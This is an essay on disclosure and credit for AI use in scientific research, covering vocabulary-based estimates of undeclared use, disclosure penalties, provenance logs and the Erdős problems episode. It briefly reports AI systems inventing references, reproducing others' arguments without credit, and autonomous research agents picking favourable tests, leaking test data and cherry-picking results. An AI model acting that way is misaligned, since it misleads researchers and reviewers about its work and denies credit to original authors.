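De Bie had received 33 replies by the time he wrote. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, and an arXiv editor promised to look into the matter. One author said AI had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used. De Bie also received replies that an AI had written.

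He recommends writing the statement like a methods section, naming the model, the theorem or lemma it worked on, and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. Someone reading Maya's paper could learn from such a statement that a model proved Lemma 4, which "we used AI for assistance" would not reveal. He also thinks authors should declare money or early access from AI companies.

### Estimated use and declared use

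Researchers estimate undeclared AI use from vocabulary. AI models use certain words unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore", and these words became much more common after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak have the simplest method for estimating how many papers had AI help. Suppose that without AI a share h of papers would contain a given word, and that a share q actually do. If a share β of papers had AI help, and a share m of those contain the word, then q = (1 − β)h + βm. Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts had AI help. Counting the abstracts that contain at least one of many such words brings m close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share.

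*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had AI help with the writing by December 2025. Its estimates for all of 2025 range from 28% for papers from the United Kingdom to 85% for those from South Korea, which suggests that much of the help is with English.

The method assumes that people would have gone on using these words as they did before 2023. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) tests that assumption on 207,111 astronomy papers. Saad and Ting counted the marker words in each paper, adjusted for its length, and compared it with papers from before 2020 and with 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use. Their main estimate is that 54% of the 2025 papers were written with AI assistance.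 The estimate rises to 80% under another assumption about how the words would have spread without AI, and it never fell below 36% in their checks. Of the 2025 papers, 0.81% declared any AI use, or about one for every 66 that showed traces of it.

Counts from other fields support the same conclusion. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers engineering articles, *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) covers medical preprints on medRxiv, and *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* cites a study of 196 orthopaedics articles.

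| Papers | Declared AI use | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, 2025 | 0.81% | 54% |
| Leading journals in all fields, early 2025 | 0.43% | About 40 times the declared share |
| Orthopaedics | 1.0% | 89.8% |
| Engineering, 2025 | 3.7% | Not estimated |
| Medical preprints, 2025 | 3.61% | Not estimated |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | 64% | Not estimated |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they exaggerate how many authors broke a rule. Much of the undeclared use is probably language polishing, which, De Bie notes, authors often don't have to declare. When looking for statements, He and Bu checked only the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed the separate declaration that Elsevier asks for. They also found that AI use grew as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without.

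A larger problem for credit is that vocabulary shows only whether a model was used on the prose. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compares AI detection with disclosure in economics working papers. About one in eight papers that a detector flagged as AI-like disclosed AI use, and only one in seven of the papers that disclosed it had been flagged. Most of the economists who disclosed AI use reported using it on their data or code. Counting words like "delve" would miss a paper whose prose is entirely human but whose analysis was written by AI.

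ICLR's rate is high because the conference encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI, and most did. For 2027 the section is compulsory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of the new statements and found no denial of AI use in any of them. In 61 papers AI had helped only with the text or similar tasks, in 37 also with code, and in 37 with ideas, analysis or proofs. In 24 it had done research work largely on its own. The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method.

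Authors clearly do answer the form. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed statements of AI use. His *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) opens with his own statement, which lists fact-checking, a search for legal precedents, help with the bibliography and finding words when he could remember only their definitions. Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

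### Why authors stay silent

Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports that 74% of researchers in its survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use. About 2,600 people took part, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use.

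Some authors knowingly leave their AI use undeclared. He and Bu suggest that they fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviews and damage to their reputations. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that authors who declare that they used AI for translation reveal that English is not their first language, which reviewers may hold against them. They suggest hiding this part of the declaration from reviewers until the review is over.

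Caparelli Piochi argues that refusing authorship to AI systems, without recognising their contributions in some other way, encourages researchers to hide those contributions and claim all the credit.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose Maya's paper would get 100 points of credit if readers thought she had found the proof herself, 70 if she declared that a model found it, and none if she stayed silent and somebody found out. On average, silence gets her more credit if the chance of discovery is below 30%. At present the chance is surely much lower, because detectors make mistakes and would find nothing in a 15-page rewrite in Maya's own words.

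Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as a model's output, may make AI use slightly easier to detect. Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* reports that Anthropic is adding a watermark to its newer Claude models, but that the watermark can produce false alarms and that text without one may still have come from an AI. Even a perfect watermark would not reveal that a person took an idea from a model and wrote it up themselves.

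The alternative is to reduce the credit researchers lose by declaring AI use. If colleagues gave Maya 95 points for her question, checking and clear explanation, hiding her AI use would benefit her only if the chance of discovery were below 5%. Schemes that give users little credit for work a chatbot could have done increase the loss from declaring AI use.

### Does disclosure lower ratings?

Experiments on people mostly find a penalty for known AI use. Leysen and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann, who found that people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, and Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that people see known AI users as less competent. The penalty grows with the AI's role. Readers penalize AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and an "AI-generated" label on a news headline does harm mainly because readers assume that no human was involved.

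Akpinar and colleagues found a different result when they gave machine-learning experts three versions of paper abstracts, written by people, generated by a model, or written by people and edited by a model. Readers who knew which was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess, and they most often preferred the edited version. Going by Mohapatra and Pruthi's account of the study, this may be because readers without labels speculated about where the text came from instead of judging it. A clear statement of AI use may reassure readers where everyone already suspects it.

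Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which conferences increasingly use. They took 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and made up to nine versions of each, changing only the text of the AI statement. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10.

Declaring AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any of the six reviewers' ratings, with average changes between −0.07 and +0.13 points. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, and the largest drop in an ordinary rating was 0.48 points, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six lowered their ratings when the statement gave AI credit for everything, by 0.22 to 4.12 points.

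Half a point in rating can decide whether a paper is accepted. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, one accepted paper at a time declared agent use while its competitors declared no AI. Where the drop in rating was significant, the reviewer's rejection rate for these papers was mostly 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when it reviewed them a second time without the declaration.

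The agent statement was blunter than most real ones. Among the statements reporting AI use, only the one saying that AI had done everything had no author taking responsibility, and reviewers may have reacted to that omission. The experiment can't show how human referees would behave, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI statement alone changes a human referee's rating.

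They consider the penalty a bias, because the papers were otherwise identical, and they suggest that conferences collect the statements without showing them to reviewers, which they compare to hiding authors' names. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a referee can infer little about whether the experiments are sound from an author's university, while an agent that ran them unsupervised may have made mistakes that aren't apparent from the paper. A referee who learns that an agent worked unsupervised should ask for the code. If the referee can't get it, there is some reason for doubt, but taking off half a point without checking anything is a poor way to express that doubt.

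### When everyone on the team uses a chatbot

Even honest authors may not know what to declare, because they can't tell which ideas were theirs. Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, and his colleagues call this problem "contribution dissolution". *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a workshop that Riedl helped to organise, argues that it begins with individuals, who develop ideas in conversation with a chatbot and soon forget who suggested what. It cites experiments by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often misremembered where content had come from, particularly when they had done some steps themselves and left others to AI.

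The uncertainty then spreads through the team. Suppose Maya, Ben and Chidi each talk an idea through with a chatbot before a meeting, and another program summarises the meeting. Ben raises a half-formed objection there that changes the project's direction, but the summary turns it into a polished paragraph under Maya's proposal. A month later all three remember the paragraph but not the objection, so Ben loses the credit even though no one has lied.

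Before chatbots, Ben's colleagues would have watched him make the objection and defend it. Imteyaz and colleagues call this a witnessed contribution. They think it matters for accountability as well as credit, because people can hold Ben to an idea he has had to defend. A polished paragraph from Ben's chatbot doesn't show whether he could defend the idea himself.

Imteyaz and colleagues support their argument with a few experiments, but they have not measured how often teams lose track of credit in this way. People also forgot which idea was whose long before 2022. A recording of the meeting would protect Ben better than his memory or a summary, and AI has made recordings much easier to search.

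The idea does explain why disclosure statements can be sincere but wrong. The proposal's own acknowledgements show how hard the line is to draw. Imteyaz and colleagues write that they used Claude and Grammarly, with complete oversight, to refine language and "streamline the structure". In the same paper, they warn that an agent that "cleans up" a team's notes may restructure the argument and move the credit for key ideas.

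### Why a model's output seldom shows its sources

An author who remembers every prompt still doesn't know where the model's ideas came from. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, to improve its predictions. Each document changes the weights slightly, and training leaves no record of which document caused which change. When the model later writes a proof, all the weights contribute.

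If someone asks a model for its sources, it composes the list as it composes everything else, by producing likely text. A model with a search tool can do better by linking to pages it has opened. Those links show what it read during that session but not which ideas it learned in training, so a later search may find a paper that resembles the argument without showing that the argument came from it.

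Specialists can estimate how much a model's answer would change if one document had been left out of its training data. The calculation takes a lot of computing power for large models, and it requires the weights and the training data, which the leading companies don't release.

Some references that models supply don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers added to arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 invented references, and papers added to PubMed Central, a medical archive, contained 8,140. Most were in papers that had only a few each. Conferences have the same problem. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 100 non-existent references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

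A missing reference is much harder to notice than an invented one, which anyone can catch by looking it up. Only a reader who already knows the earlier paper will see that its author deserved credit.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website listing the more than a thousand problems Paul Erdős left behind, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

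Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI mathematician later at the centre of the Navier–Stokes dispute, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, but maintained that this was a real achievement because such searches are hard.

Old solutions can be hard to find because they sit in obscure journals, use different terminology, or appear as remarks in papers about something else. GPT-5 had helped return credit to people whose work Bloom had missed, but the announcement wrongly presented a search through other people's results as a series of discoveries.

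The mistake is harder to catch when a model writes out a proof itself and names no source. In January 2026 a team including Google DeepMind researchers reported giving a Gemini-based system 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They resolved 13. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and neither the model's output nor its users identify the source.

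A correct proof does not show that a problem was previously unsolved, because that is a claim about the whole literature. The episode is no evidence that AI can only repeat what people have written, as AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, such as the unit-distance problem in May 2026.

### How often AI-generated research borrows

In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, who also studied disclosure statements, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI systems and told them to assume that plagiarism was possible and look for its source. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched an existing paper's step by step or borrowed heavily from it, without credit. Plagiarism detection software did poorly because the documents expressed the same ideas in different words.

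The instruction to search matters because referees normally ask whether a paper seems new to them, and an idea taken from a paper they don't know will seem new. Fifty documents is a small sample, and newer systems that search the literature as they work may borrow less or cite more, but they may also disguise what they borrow more thoroughly.

In August 2026, OpenAI used Stephen Miller's argument without crediting him, which shows that a company's own checks can miss uncredited use. Miller could complain because he was alive, interested and following the news. Authors who have died or left research depend on someone else to notice.

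### The duty to search

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks human authors to search for the earlier work behind a new result and credit it, because AI tools are known to attribute ideas badly. Authors who can't establish the sources should say so in the paper. The declaration holds authors alone responsible for making sure citations to earlier work are complete and accurate, even if a model chose them.

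The Declaration requires more of authors than the old custom of citing what they used. Maya never used the 1987 paper whose argument reached her through the model, but she has to search for it because the model may have used it.

The Declaration doesn't specify how much searching is enough. Maya could reasonably ask several models whether anyone has proved Lemma 4 before, and then check the papers they find. The Erdős episode showed that models are good at such searches. She could also send the proof to two specialists before posting it. If she finds no earlier proof, she might write: "A model found the proof of Lemma 4. We searched for earlier versions in graph theory and coding theory, asked two specialists, and found none. We cannot trace the idea further."

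That sentence is useful because it lists where she looked, so a reader who knows a third field can tell that she didn't look there. A general sentence about the limits of attribution wouldn't help readers, and authors might soon copy it from one another, like the statement in 95 ICLR papers.

Those who publish most will find this duty hardest to meet. Maya can search for one lemma in an afternoon or two. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October, and a careful search at two days per manuscript would take one person more than five years of working days. A company that can produce proofs this fast should be able to pay for the search, and if it can't, it could publish more slowly.

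### What a log of the work can settle

Provenance is the record of where each part of a work came from, including prompts, drafts and sources. It lets other people check a disclosure statement, which is the author's summary from memory.

Binkyte and colleagues built an example record for a literature review that a model helped to write. It lists the model and its settings, the instructions the model received, the intermediate drafts and what the authors checked. It also contains digital fingerprints, short codes computed from each file that change if even one character in the file changes. Authors can therefore publish a file's code, keep the file private during anonymous peer review, and prove later that they haven't altered it.

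Such records reveal errors that are easy to miss in a finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two open-source systems that run research projects on their own. The systems had picked favourable tests, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and selected their best results afterwards. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these flaws. Mo wants research software to record everything automatically, because nobody can reconstruct 10,000 overnight experiments from memory.

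Logs are much less useful for some questions about credit.

| Question about Maya's paper | What a complete log can show |
|---|---|
| Who first wrote down the key property, Maya or the model? | The answer, with a date |
| Did the model propose the step or carry out her instruction? | Usually the answer |
| Which papers did the model open? | The full list |
| Which papers shaped the model in training? | Nothing |
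| Did Maya already have the idea before she typed anything? | Nothing, unless she kept notes |
| Would she have found the proof without the model? | Nothing |
| How much credit should she get? | Evidence, but no answer |

Imteyaz and colleagues designed an exercise to make the same point. Participants receive a report, its drafts and a full log of the team's conversations with AI. They have to work out who thought of the central framing, whose view prevailed in a disagreement, which contributions the AI's rewriting removed, and who should answer for the report if it is wrong. The organisers expect participants to find no definitive answers in the log. They call the belief that better records would solve such problems "the documentation trap".

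The organisers are right about the last of those questions. *When No One Owns the Judgment* similarly argues that a trace can serve as evidence, but people still have to decide whether a contribution was legitimate and whether it should reduce somebody's professional credit. The organisers seem too pessimistic about the other questions. A log that shows the framing first appearing in the model's reply on 3 March, two days before Ben proposed it, is strong evidence that it came from the model, even though Ben could have already thought of it himself.

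*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) points out that tools which trace who wrote each passage don't show how the goals behind the text took shape. A model may steer a project by suggesting which question to ask without writing any of the paper.

Publishing only the prompts doesn't help much. Riedl told Northeastern Global News that a conversation often runs over several days and also draws on the chatbot's memory of earlier ones. A reader who typed the same prompts would get different answers. Binkyte and colleagues warn that even with the same settings, a rerun may not reproduce the text exactly.

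A log can also be incomplete. If Maya keeps her own records, she can leave out her use of a second chatbot, and fingerprints prove only that nobody has changed the files she included. Companies hold fuller records of what their models did, but their customers would have to trust them to release those records honestly, and a company in a dispute over priority has reasons to be selective. A full log would also contain Maya's unpublished ideas, including the questions she wants to work on next.

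The largest logs are too long for anyone to read in full. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, which would take one person about 1,700 years to read at an ordinary speed without sleep. Investigators can still search a log of that size for particular things, such as the first mention of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Christoph Trattner, an information scientist at the University of Bergen, proposes that researchers keep a brief record of the choices AI shaped as they work, so that others can check those choices. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (2026), he observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI systems now help researchers decide what to study.

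This partly answers Imteyaz and colleagues' strongest objection, that the information needed for credit may never have existed. If Maya writes "the model suggested restricting to planar networks, and I agreed because the general case looked hopeless" on the day it happens, she creates that information while she still remembers the exchange. She could write the note dishonestly, or flatter herself without meaning to, but a dated note that she can compare with the log is better evidence than a sentence she writes eight months later, when she has to describe the AI's role on the journal's form.
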